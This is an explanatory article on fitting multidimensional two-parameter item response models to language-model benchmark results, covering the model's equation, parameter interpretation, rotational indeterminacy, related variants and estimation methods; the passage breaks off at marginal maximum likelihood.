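# Using a two-parameter multidimensional item response model to summarise language-model benchmark results

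## From a table of right and wrong answers to a response model

The two-parameter multidimensional item response model is a statistical model of test results that psychometricians, who study educational and psychological measurement, developed for people sitting exams. Researchers have since fitted it to the results of large language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Fitting it gives each language model a short list of abilities and each question a set of weights and a difficulty. The method belongs to item response theory (IRT), a family of response models, which are formulas for the probability that a given test-taker answers a given question correctly. These models separate the test-taker's ability from the properties of the question.

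### What an average leaves out

The data form a response matrix, a table with one row for each language model and one column for each item (a single scored question or task). A cell holds 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. In the invented example below, three language models answer two mathematics items and two law items.

| Language model | Maths 1 | Maths 2 | Law 1 | Law 2 | Accuracy |
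|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

A leaderboard typically shows only the last column. A and B tie in that column, although they have no correct answer in common. A law firm choosing among the three might well want B, even though its accuracy is lower than C's. The average also gives every item the same weight, so a correct answer to the hardest question counts no more than a correct answer to the easiest.

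Real benchmarks contain such ties too. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Two of the larger models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, scored 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven answers. Yet OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order, and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects. Luo and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration from roughly 900,000 possible pairs, so it shows that such reversals occur, but not how common they are.

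An average is also a poor predictor of success on a single question. DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning, averages 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. As Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), we can't tell from that figure how the model's chance of solving a very easy AIME problem differs from its chance of solving a very hard one.

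### The logistic function and the one-ability 2PL

A response model has to link an ability, which can be any number, to a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. The logistic function makes the link:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ(z) is 0.5 at z = 0, about 0.88 at z = 2 and about 0.12 at z = −2. It approaches 1 as z increases and 0 as z decreases. Its inverse is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), so a logit of z is equivalent to a probability of σ(z).

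The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) combines the ability θ of a language model with two properties of the item:

logit P(correct) = a(θ − b)

The difficulty b is the ability θ at which a language model has an even chance of success. The discrimination a determines how quickly that chance changes as ability moves away from b. For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, a language model with θ = 0 has a logit of 1.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.75, which gives a chance of 0.32. For one with θ = 1, the logit is +0.75 and the chance is 0.68. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two chances would be 0.44 and 0.56, and an answer to the item would be much weaker evidence of which language model was more able. The curve is steepest at θ = b, where its slope is a/4, or 0.375 when a = 1.5.

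The ability scale has no natural zero or unit. Analysts usually set the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 among the test-takers used to fit the model, so θ = 1 means one standard deviation above that group's average. The 2PL also has no lower limit to account for guessing. As θ falls, the predicted chance of success falls towards 0, even on a four-option question where a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time.

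If every item has the same discrimination, the 2PL reduces to the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

logit P(correct) = θ − b

The common value of a disappears into the unit of θ. The Rasch model matters for benchmarks because it is the case in which a plain count of correct answers loses no information about ability. Suppose that, for a given ability, answers to different items are independent. Write Yⱼ for the answer to item j and S for the number of correct answers. The probability of a whole row of the response matrix is then

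exp(θS − Σ Yⱼbⱼ) / Π (1 + exp(θ − bⱼ))

where the sum and the product run over all items. Ability and answers meet only in the term θS, so two language models with the same S get the same estimate of θ, whichever items they solved. In the 2PL the weighted count Σ aⱼYⱼ takes the place of S, and a success on a highly discriminating item counts for more. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, draws the practical conclusion that evaluators should test whether the Rasch model fits before they trust an average score.

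There is some evidence against assuming equal discriminations. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which counts a safe reply to a prompt as the correct answer, reports discriminations that vary roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Likelihood-ratio tests, which compare how well two nested statistical models fit the same data, rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. These benchmarks measure safe behaviour, so the result may not hold for mathematics or law, but it makes equal discriminations a poor default.

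### When one ability is too few

In a one-ability 2PL with positive discriminations, as Luo and colleagues note, a language model with a higher θ has a higher chance of success on every item. Suppose that, in the invented table, the two mathematics items have a discrimination of 2, the two law items have a discrimination of 0.5, and all four have a difficulty of 0. The ability that makes A's row of answers most probable is then 0.86, and for B it is −0.86. The unequal discriminations break the tie between A and B, but they put the chance of success on a law item at 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, although B solved both law items and A solved neither. No choice of difficulties and positive discriminations can put A ahead on mathematics and B ahead on law.

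With only four items, luck could explain the pattern. Luck is a much less likely explanation in a suite that mixes hundreds of mathematics questions with hundreds of law questions, and some developers specialise their language models in one domain.

There is some evidence of this problem in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of about 14,000 questions from many school and professional subjects. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single ability to MMLU and compares the average discrimination of the questions in each subject. High-school government and politics and high-school psychology are among the three highest. College mathematics, abstract algebra and high-school mathematics are the three lowest, so the single ability is only weakly related to success on those questions. This could be because mathematics requires a separate ability,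 or because the questions were so hard that many of the language models were guessing.

A single ability can still summarise some data fairly well. Stanford AIMS Lab arranged the answers of 50 language models to 100 items from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, in a table with rows and columns sorted by their totals. Correct answers became less frequent from one corner of the table to the opposite one, much as they would if each answer depended on one ability per model and one difficulty per item. However, sorting by totals creates a faint gradient even in random data, so this pattern alone is not enough to determine how many abilities a benchmark needs.

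The multidimensional 2PL removes the limit by replacing the single θ with a vector of abilities and giving each item a separate weight for each ability. A can then rank above B on mathematics and below it on law. It is harder to establish what the extra abilities stand for, as another pair of language models from the BBH data shows. On 250 items that ask for the humorous edit of a name, two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only four correct answers. One was ahead by about 30 percentage points on items where option A was correct, and the other was ahead by about 35 points where option C was correct. A bias towards particular option letters seems a likelier cause than two separate humour abilities, but a response model with a spare dimension could treat such a bias as an ability. Errors in the answer key can also reverse which language model is ahead.

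### Origins

Testing programmes long relied on the total score, which classical test theory treats as a true score plus measurement error. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review by Chen, Li and colleagues, explains that this approach suits tests in which everyone answers the same items and works less well otherwise. In IRT, an analyst who already has the item parameters can estimate a person's ability from a subset of the items. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick laid out a general framework for response models in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), and Allan Birnbaum's contribution to that book introduced the 2PL, with one ability. In *An Extension of the Two-Parameter Logistic Model to the Multidimensional Latent Space*, McKinley and Reckase (1983) objected that all the response models in common use still assumed a single ability, which excluded a wide range of tests. The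 few multidimensional alternatives had seen little use, partly because analysts lacked practical ways to estimate their parameters. The report, written for the US Office of Naval Research, set out the properties of the multidimensional 2PL and a procedure for fitting it. Morillo-Cuadrado and Luzardo-Verde (2025), in *A Generalized Definition of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Parameters*, still count it among the most important and widely used multidimensional response models.

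Much later, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought the method to language processing in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, by their own account the first to do so. They started with 180 pairs of sentences and estimated the item parameters from the answers of nearly 1,000 online workers to each pair. The task was to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A program's ability score therefore placed it relative to people, and high accuracy did not always bring a high score. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021) instead fitted response models to the answers of 161 question-answering systems on 11,873 items from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark. One of their variants had several dimensions, but its published formula gave each item a single discrimination for all of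 them, whereas the multidimensional 2PL has one for each ability. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) then applied the multidimensional 2PL to large language-model benchmarks, including MMLU and the Open LLM Leaderboard, in *tinyBenchmarks*. They wanted to reduce the computation needed for evaluation, since testing one language model on HELM, a broad suite of tests, can take more than 4,000 hours on graphics processors.

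### Three uses of the fitted response model

Researchers use a fitted response model to describe language models, describe items, and predict unobserved scores, and each use needs a different kind of evidence.

To describe a language model, an analyst reports its ability vector alongside its accuracy or instead of it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) treats explanation as the main use of a response model, ahead of prediction. Explanation here includes both placing language models on an ability scale and describing the properties of items. The description is useful only if the estimated abilities stay much the same when the analyst changes the items or the other language models in the fit. A label such as "mathematical ability" needs further evidence, such as results from tests outside the benchmark.

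Item parameters help the people who build and maintain benchmarks. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021) applies IRT to the answers of 18 language models on 29 datasets, and finds that some well-known datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, no longer separated the strong language models of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for items with negative discrimination, on which abler systems do worse. The most extreme case in SQuAD 2.0 asked why demand for rentals had decreased, and the answer key gave a rise in demand for higher-quality housing. They took negative discrimination as a sign of annotation error, but a person has to read the item to confirm the error. Stanford AIMS Lab describes such a check by Truong and colleagues, who used related statistics to flag suspect questions in nine benchmarks. In the best case, human experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspect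 questions were invalid. Zhou and colleagues warn that item parameters also depend strongly on which language models went into the fit. An item that separates weak language models well may be useless for strong ones, so an analyst needs to repeat the fit on a different group of models before treating an item's discrimination as a lasting property of the question.

Maia Polo and colleagues use the response model for prediction. They run a new language model on a small set of items, estimate its ability vector from those answers, and use the response model to predict its probability of success on each item it has not attempted. They then combine the observed answers with the predicted probabilities to estimate its score on the full benchmark. This use can be tested directly by withholding answers that are already on file, predicting them, and comparing the predictions with the actual answers.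 Accurate predictions would justify running fewer items, but they would not show what the abilities mean, because different sets of ability vectors and item weights can give exactly the same probabilities.

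## The equation and what its parameters mean

The multidimensional 2PL gives the probability that a language model with abilities θ answers an item correctly as

P(correct) = σ(α·θ − β)

where σ is the logistic function and α·θ is the weighted sum α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂ + … over all the abilities. The ability vector θ holds d numbers for each language model. The discrimination vector α holds d weights for each item, and β is one further number for the item. The analyst chooses the dimension d, and setting d = 1 brings back the one-ability 2PL.

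Each weight is the change in the log-odds of success when the matching ability rises by one unit and the others stay the same. A weight near zero means that the ability has little effect on the chance of success, and a negative weight means that a higher ability lowers that chance.

### β is an intercept

Maia Polo and colleagues describe β, the difficulty parameter, as a bias term that sets the chance of success, σ(−β), when every ability is zero. Despite its name, β isn't a point on an ability scale. With one ability, a(θ − b) expands to aθ − ab, so β equals ab, the product of the discrimination a and the difficulty b, which is a point on that scale.

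Two one-ability items can both have β = 1 but differ in difficulty b. An item with a discrimination of 2 has a difficulty of 0.5, while one with a discrimination of 0.5 has a difficulty of 2. A language model with θ = 0 has a 0.27 chance of answering either item correctly, but its θ would need to rise four times as much to reach a 0.5 chance on the second item as on the first. Sorting a benchmark's items by β therefore doesn't sort them by the ability needed to answer them.

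The sign before the intercept also varies between publications. Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*, use a plus sign, so a high value means an easy item. Anyone who takes item parameters from a software package needs to check which convention the package follows.

### Overall discrimination and difficulty

Two summaries put the item back on a familiar footing. Let ‖α‖ = √(α₁² + α₂² + …) be the length of the discrimination vector, and let t = α·θ/‖α‖ be the language model's position along the direction in which α points. Then

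α·θ − β = ‖α‖t − β = ‖α‖(t − β/‖α‖)

The right-hand side is an ordinary one-ability 2PL, in which t is the ability along α, ‖α‖ is the discrimination and β/‖α‖ is the difficulty. A change in ability at right angles to α leaves t the same, so it does not affect the probability of a correct answer. The probability rises fastest in the direction of α, with a maximum slope of ‖α‖/4 where the probability is 1/2.

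In *An Introduction to Multidimensional IRT with mirt*, Briggs calls these summaries MDISC and MDIFF, following the psychometrician Mark Reckase. Briggs also uses the angles between α and the axes to show which mixture of abilities the item measures. The table shows MDISC, MDIFF and the angles for two invented items.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination vector α | (1.5, 0.2) | (0.3, 1.2) |
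| Intercept β | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance for a language model at (0, 0) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Chance for a language model at (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Chance for a language model at (0, 1) | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Overall discrimination ‖α‖ | 1.51 | 1.24 |
| Difficulty along the item's direction β/‖α‖ | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| Angle from the first axis | 8° | 76° |

For the language model with abilities (1, 0), the logit on item A is 1.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.5 = 1.0, which gives a 0.73 probability of a correct answer. On item B, the logit is 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, which gives a probability of 0.33. Item A measures almost only the first ability, while item B measures mostly the second.

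Item B has the higher difficulty, yet the language model at (0, 1) does better on B than on A. The two difficulties are distances along different directions, so the item with the higher difficulty is not necessarily harder for every language model. Comparing difficulties is reliable only for items with roughly the same direction.

Both summaries also assume that abilities are uncorrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. If the abilities correlate, the standard deviation of α·θ across language models is √(αᵀΦα), where Φ is the abilities' correlation matrix. For an item with α = (1, 1) and abilities that correlate at 0.8, this is 1.90, while the length ‖α‖ is 1.41.

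### Strength in one ability can offset weakness in another

Psychometricians call the multidimensional 2PL compensatory because it adds the abilities together, so a higher value on one can make up for a lower value on another. With two abilities, all the ability pairs that give the same probability of a correct answer to an item lie on a straight line. For example, language models at (0, 0.83), (1, 0.58) and (2, 0.33) all have a 50% chance of answering item B correctly.

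The ratio of an item's two weights determines how much of one ability makes up for a shortfall in the other. On item B, four extra units of the first ability make up for one unit less of the second. On item A, it takes 7.5 extra units of the second ability to make up for one unit less of the first. Few language models would differ by 7.5 standard deviations, so in practice the second ability can hardly compensate for the first on item A.

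Compensation is implausible when an item has several requirements and a language model must meet all of them. Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, give the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x as an example: a learner who can handle fractions but not equations, or the reverse, can't solve it. A physics problem written in Korean is a similar case for language models, since no amount of physics helps one that can't read the question. For such items, the non-compensatory form multiplies separate chances of success:

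P(correct) = σ(a₁(θ₁ − b₁)) × σ(a₂(θ₂ − b₂)) × …

The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Suppose a language model has abilities (3, −3), all the weights are 1, and all the difficulties are 0. The product form gives it a 0.05 chance of answering correctly, and the compensatory form gives it a 0.5 chance. If either ability were enough, as when a problem can be solved by either algebra or brute-force search, the chance would be 0.95. The compensatory form lies between these two extremes, so it is a reasonable default when nobody knows how the abilities combine, but it describes items at either extreme poorly.

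*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the one direct comparison of the product and compensatory forms on language models. It tested 11 language models on 1,040 planning problems under up to three prompting conditions, and treated each pairing of language model and condition as a separate test-taker. A product form with two abilities fitted best on two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. It also predicted withheld answers better than the two-ability compensatory form, with an average log loss of 0.325 against 0.353 (lower is better) and an accuracy of 86.1% against 84.7%.

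However, the compensatory form in that comparison had no free discriminations. Its logit was θ₁ + θ₂ minus a difficulty. Since θ₁ + θ₂ is a single number for each language model, this form was equivalent to a one-ability Rasch model, which explains why it barely improved on the explicit one-ability version, at 0.357. The experiment is good evidence that one ability with equal weights is too simple for these planning problems. It doesn't show that the product form would beat a multidimensional 2PL whose items can weight the abilities differently.

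If the product form is right and an analyst fits the compensatory form anyway, the estimates suffer mainly for test-takers whose skills are uneven. Suppose an item is easy on the first skill and hard on the second. The fitted compensatory form puts most of the item's weight on the second skill, because that skill decides the outcome for typical test-takers. Someone very strong in the second skill but very weak in the first will usually fail the item, although the fitted form predicts success. Each such failure lowers the estimate of their strong skill. Tamano and colleagues derived this mechanism mathematically and also found that both skills are slightly overestimated for people near the average. Earlier simulations that they review found little difference in average error between the two forms, particularly when the skills correlate strongly. The compensatory form could therefore fit a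 benchmark well overall and still give a biased profile for a specialised language model, the case in which a multidimensional profile matters most.

### Why the data do not determine the axes

The equation has a more basic limitation, which no amount of data can remove. Take any vector μ and any d × d matrix M that has an inverse, and define new parameters for every language model and every item:

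θ* = Mθ + μ

α* = (M⁻¹)ᵀα

β* = β + α*·μ

Substituting them into the logit gives

α*·θ* − β* = αᵀM⁻¹(Mθ + μ) − β − αᵀM⁻¹μ = α·θ − β

Both sets of parameters give the same logit, and therefore the same probability, for each language model on each item. They fit any response matrix equally well, so adding more language models or items wouldn't help distinguish between them.

Three special cases cover the changes analysts meet in practice. If M leaves θ unchanged and μ is not zero, the zero point shifts. If M multiplies each ability by its own factor, the units change. If M rotates the axes while keeping them at right angles, α rotates with θ and β stays the same.

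A rotation of 45° moves the language models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Item A's discrimination vector becomes (1.20, −0.92), and item B's becomes (1.06, 0.64). On the old axes, one language model had the first ability and the other had the second. On the new axes, they are equal in a shared ability and differ only in a second one, which now lowers the chance of success on item A. The four chances in the table remain 0.73, 0.33, 0.43 and 0.55, so the same fitted response model can be correctly described as either "two separate skills" or "one general skill plus a leaning".

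### What a standard-normal prior fixes

For several abilities, analysts usually extend the convention of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 by assuming that the abilities are uncorrelated and follow a standard normal distribution. Fixing the means rules out shifts, and fixing the variances rules out changes of units. Fixing the correlations at zero as well rules out every M except rotations and reflections, which leave a standard normal distribution unchanged.

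With d abilities, d(d − 1)/2 angles remain free, which is one angle for two abilities, 10 for five and 45 for ten. If the analyst fixes only the means and variances and lets the abilities correlate, as Chen and Zhang prefer, the axes need not be at right angles and the number of free angles doubles. A prior that gives the discriminations a nonzero mean can narrow the choice of axes, but then the prior, rather than the data, determines them.

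Reversing the sign of an axis is one kind of reflection. Briggs fitted two abilities to the answers of 4,493 school students on 20 reading items, and the software's default output gave all 20 items a negative weight on the first ability, although nothing was wrong with the fit. Rotating the axes with varimax, a standard method, changed the first item's weights from (−1.90, −0.50) to (1.13, 1.61) but left its overall discrimination at 1.97 and its intercept at 3.32.

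The sign of an axis is arbitrary, since reversing the axis would not change any prediction, but it can mislead readers. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), fitted to the results of 100 language models on 16 benchmarks, has an axis labelled "safety". Scores on that axis correlate at about −0.9 with results on several tests of resistance to jailbreaks and harmful requests. The most likely explanation is that higher scores on the axis indicate less safe behaviour.

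With a single ability, only the sign remains undetermined, and requiring positive discriminations fixes it. In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) prove that non-negative discriminations preserve the rank order of the parameters even when the zero and the unit are free. This holds for abilities and discriminations, but the order of the intercepts also needs a fixed zero, because shifting every θ by c changes an item's intercept by ac, which differs from item to item. With two or more abilities, the rank order on an axis can change too, as in the 45° example, where the language model that led on the first axis ended up tied.

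### Choosing the axes

One way to fix the rotation is to decide in advance which items may depend on which abilities and set the other weights to zero. Psychometricians record these choices in a Q-matrix, which has a row for each item and a column for each ability. An entry of 1 means the weight can be non-zero, and 0 means it is fixed at zero. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the first three of five items measure one ability and the last three measure another, so the third item measures both. If the zeros are well placed, the axes cannot be rotated without making some of those weights non-zero.

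With two uncorrelated abilities, setting one discrimination parameter to zero is enough to fix the rotation of the axes. If item A is allowed to depend only on the first ability, its vector becomes (1.51, 0), item B's becomes (0.46, 1.15), and no probability changes. A sign convention then fixes the direction of each axis. Further zeros restrict the probabilities, so they are claims about the items and can be wrong.

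Analysts of safety benchmarks have used both loose and strict versions of the model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) describes an exploratory form, in which every item may have a weight on every ability, and two confirmatory forms, in which some weights are fixed at zero in advance. The first confirmatory form has separate abilities for standard, contextual and copyright requests, and the second has an ability for each of seven subject domains. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* shows that its analysis is equivalent to a response model in which each item depends only on the ability for its own benchmark, and the eight abilities may correlate. This makes each ability easy to identify, but the paper acknowledges that if responses to an item about harm also depend on truthfulness, the "harm" ability becomes a blend of the two.

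Without such prior knowledge, analysts can fit the response model freely and rotate the result afterwards. A rotation method searches for axes on which each item has a few large weights and many near zero. Varimax keeps the axes at right angles, and oblique methods let them correlate. Chen and Zhang point out that rotation never produces exact zeros, and describe penalised estimators that do. All of these methods assume that the true weights are mostly zero. If most benchmark questions draw on several abilities at once, a rotation method will still return tidy-looking axes, and analysts can't detect the mistake from the fit to the data.

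The product form does not have this freedom. Its lines of equal probability curve and flatten out parallel to the axes, so rotating the axes changes the predictions. This helps anyone who wants to interpret the abilities, but only if the product form is correct.

### Which statements survive

The next table shows how each kind of change affects the quantities analysts report. A change of units here means multiplying each ability by its own positive factor.

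| Quantity | Shift of zero | Change of units | Rotation or reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success on an item | same | same | same |
| Intercept β | changes | same | same |
| Overall discrimination ‖α‖ | same | changes | same |
| Difficulty β/‖α‖ | changes | changes | same |
| Distance between two language models | same | changes | same |
| Angle between two items | same | changes | same |
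| Order of two language models on one axis | same | same | can change |
| An item's weight on one axis | same | changes | changes |

Changing the ability axes doesn't affect predictions if the item parameters are adjusted to match. Distances between language models depend on the scale of the axes, so they can be interpreted only once the analyst has stated it. On the standard-normal scale, the language models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart whatever the rotation. If the analyst doubled every language model's value on the second ability and halved the items' weights on it, these two models would be 2.24 apart, but every prediction would stay the same.

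Claims such as "dimension 2 is reasoning" or "this language model is higher on dimension 2" can be interpreted only if the analyst also says what fixed the axes. Comparing coordinates from two separate fits requires the same information, because the coordinates may differ by a rotation even if the fits agree on every probability. To describe performance on mathematics, for example, it is safer to average the discrimination vectors of the mathematics items and report each language model's position along that direction. Rotation doesn't change this position, because it depends on named items rather than an arbitrary axis.

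### The same equation as a matrix factorisation

Readers from machine learning may recognise the multidimensional 2PL as logistic matrix factorisation, a method common in recommender systems. Stack the ability vectors of N language models into a matrix Θ with N rows, and the discrimination vectors of J items into a matrix A with J rows. The table of logits is then

X = ΘAᵀ − 1βᵀ

where 1 is a column of N ones and β now holds the intercepts of all J items. Each cell of the response matrix is a coin toss with probability σ(X). The response model amounts to the assumption that this large table of logits has a rank of at most d + 1. Qu and colleagues write the one-ability 2PL in this way and use the factorisation to fit it.

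The assumption compresses the data considerably. Maia Polo and colleagues analysed 395 language models on roughly 14,000 MMLU questions, which gives 5.5 million answers. With ten abilities per language model, the equation would have about 158,000 parameters. Almost all of them describe the questions, with 11 for each.

The two traditions differ mostly in purpose. Recommender systems use the factors only to fill in missing cells, so any rotation of them will do. Psychometricians want to interpret the factors, which makes the rotational indeterminacy a problem, so they add a population distribution for the abilities and constraints on the weights.

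### Close variants

**A general factor.** Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, add an ability that contributes to every item:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ_g + k·θ − δ))

θ_g is the general ability, θ is the vector of other abilities, k is the vector of the item's weights on them, and a and δ are scalars for the item. Multiplying out gives a multidimensional 2PL with one extra ability, discrimination vector (a, ak) and intercept aδ. Any multidimensional 2PL item with non-zero discrimination on the first ability can be written this way, so the equation alone restricts the model very little and can't make θ_g general.

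Krumdick and colleagues' fitting criterion is the sum of two log-likelihoods, one for the full equation and one, weighted by λ, for a(θ_g − δ) alone. The second term favours parameters for which the general ability alone predicts the answers well, so it singles out one axis. The other abilities can still rotate among themselves. A classical bifactor model is stricter, since each item may depend only on the general factor and one specific factor.

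**Vector-valued difficulty.** Another version gives each item a difficulty for every ability:

P(correct) = σ(α·(θ − β))

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, fitted the version with a separate difficulty for each ability to 14 programs that try to tell machine-written text from human writing. The separate difficulties add little information, because the logit expands to α·θ − α·β and they affect the predictions only through the single number α·β. For item A, the difficulty vectors (0.33, 0), (0, 2.5) and (0.2, 1) all give α·β = 0.5 and identical probabilities, although they suggest very different difficulties on the second ability.

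Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, and keep the vector to show difficulty relative to each ability. But once α·β is fixed, the choice among the possible vectors depends on the prior, so their separate components are weak evidence about an item. In the product form, by contrast, each difficulty has its own factor and can be estimated from the data.

**Joint embedding.** In JE-IRT, which Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities Through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, introduced, each language model has a vector m and each question has a vector q in the same space:

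P(correct) = σ(m·q/‖q‖ − ‖q‖)

The direction of q represents what the question is about, and its length represents how hard the question is. A language model at (1, 0) has a 0.40 chance of correctly answering a question at (0.6, 0.8), and a 0.20 chance for a question at (1.2, 1.6), whose vector points in the same direction but is twice as long.

Written as a multidimensional 2PL, the equation has discrimination vector q/‖q‖ and intercept ‖q‖. Every question therefore has an overall discrimination of exactly 1 and a difficulty of at least 0, so a language model at the origin has at most a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. This makes the equation more restrictive than the multidimensional 2PL, but rotating all the vectors together still leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

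In exchange, Yao and colleagues can handle new questions, because they compute q from the question's text using a pretrained text encoder and a small trained network. The ordinary response model has no parameters for a question until some language models have answered it. They also prove that their form, like the multidimensional 2PL, allows one language model to do better than another on one question and worse on a different one.

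## How the parameters are estimated

An analyst who fits the multidimensional 2PL must estimate the abilities, discriminations and intercepts from the response matrix alone. *Toward a Unified Framework for Data-Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two stages. Calibration estimates the item parameters from language models that have already answered the benchmark, usually together with the abilities of those models. Scoring then estimates the ability of a new language model while the item parameters stay fixed. Calibration is much harder because the equation multiplies the abilities by the discriminations, and both are unknown.

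### The likelihood

Let yᵢⱼ be 1 if language model i answers item j correctly and 0 otherwise, and let xᵢⱼ = αⱼ·θᵢ − βⱼ be the logit. The response model gives a correct answer the probability σ(xᵢⱼ) and an incorrect one 1 − σ(xᵢⱼ). Under local independence, the assumption that answers to different items are statistically independent once the abilities are known, the probability of the whole matrix is the product over its cells. Its logarithm is

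log L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [yᵢⱼxᵢⱼ − log(1 + exp(xᵢⱼ))]

A cell with a logit of 1 adds −0.31 to the log-likelihood if the answer is correct and −1.31 if it is wrong. The sum omits cells with no answer, which is harmless as long as whether an answer is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. The negative log-likelihood, −log L, is the binary cross-entropy loss used in machine learning.

The review of IRT by Chen and colleagues describes two traditions for handling the abilities. One treats each θᵢ as a fixed unknown number, which leads to the joint likelihood above. The other treats the abilities as random draws from a population, which leads to a marginal likelihood that averages over them. The language models on a public leaderboard are hardly random draws from any population, but avoiding that assumption has a drawback.

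### Joint maximum likelihood

Joint maximum likelihood, which Birnbaum proposed along with the 2PL, looks for the abilities and item parameters that together make log L as large as possible. The usual algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Choose starting values for the item parameters.
2. Hold the items fixed and find the best ability vector for each language model. This is a logistic regression with the discriminations as predictors.
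3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the best α and β for each item, which is another logistic regression.
4. Rescale the abilities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, adjust the items to match, and return to step 2 until log L stops rising.

Each regression uses a single row or column of the matrix, so a computer can run many at once. Chen, Li and Zhang (2017), in *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, fitted a model with ten abilities to data from 125,000 test-takers and 500 items in under three minutes on a four-core machine. However, the algorithm can stop at a local maximum, because log L isn't concave when θ and α both vary. Chen and Zhang therefore stress the importance of good starting values.

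Statisticians long avoided joint maximum likelihood for a different reason: its estimates can stay wrong however many language models are tested. Suppose a benchmark has two items, both with a discrimination of 1. Only the language models that solve exactly one item provide information about the gap in difficulty, b₂ − b₁. Let n₁ of them solve only the first item and n₂ only the second. As the number of language models grows, log(n₁/n₂) approaches the true gap, but joint maximum likelihood gives 2 log(n₁/n₂), which approaches twice the true gap. The method places the ability of each of these language models halfway between the two difficulties, so only half the gap appears in each logit, and the estimated gap has to double to fit the counts. The error persists because each additional language model adds an ability that the method must estimate from only two answers.

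Real benchmarks have thousands of items, and there the outlook is better. Chen, Li and Zhang study a constrained version, which requires √(1 + ‖θ‖²) and √(β² + ‖α‖²) to stay below a constant C, by default 5√d. If the true parameters also satisfy this limit and the analyst knows d, then with high probability the average squared error in the logits is at most a constant times

√((N + J)/(NJ))

for N language models and J items. The bound shrinks to zero when both N and J grow. The estimated probabilities then approach the true ones on average, and so do the discrimination vectors, up to a rotation and apart from a vanishing share of them.

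The formula also shows that benchmarks need data from more language models. For the 395 language models and roughly 14,000 MMLU questions in tinyBenchmarks, the square root is 0.0510. Doubling the number of questions would lower it only to 0.0507, but doubling the number of language models would lower it to 0.0366. Chen and Zhang report a later, sharper result that the average squared error in the probabilities falls in proportion to 1/min(N, J), and that for a fixed d no estimator can guarantee a faster rate. Benchmarks nearly always have fewer language models than items, so the number of language models determines this rate. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing.

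### Majorisation-minimisation

Qu and colleagues speed up the joint fit of the one-ability 2PL by replacing the logistic regressions with least squares. Their method rests on the fact that −log L, seen as a function of one cell's logit, never curves more sharply than 1/4. A parabola with that curvature, touching the loss at the current logit, therefore lies on or above the loss everywhere. Lowering the parabola must lower the loss as well. The bottom of the parabola is at

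x + 4(y − p)

where p is the current probability of a correct answer. A cell with a logit of 0 has the target 2 after a correct answer and −2 after a wrong one.

The algorithm computes this target for every cell, then fits the abilities, discriminations and intercepts so that their logits come close to the targets. In each round, it updates the discriminations by non-negative least squares, then the intercepts, then the abilities, and then computes new targets. The loss never rises from one round to the next. As long as the estimates stay bounded and don't collapse to zero, the algorithm converges to a point where no small change improves the fit, though this may not be the best fit overall.

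Qu and colleagues' method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest competing method on six benchmarks with 2,211 language models. The parabola it uses bounds the loss for any table of logits, so the method should also work for item response models with several abilities, but they developed and tested it for only one ability.

### Marginal maximum likelihood

The marginal approach removes the abilities from the problem. It assumes that they follow a known distribution φ, usually the standard normal, and averages the probability of each row over that distribution:

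L = Πᵢ ∫ [Πⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | θ)] φ(θ) dθ

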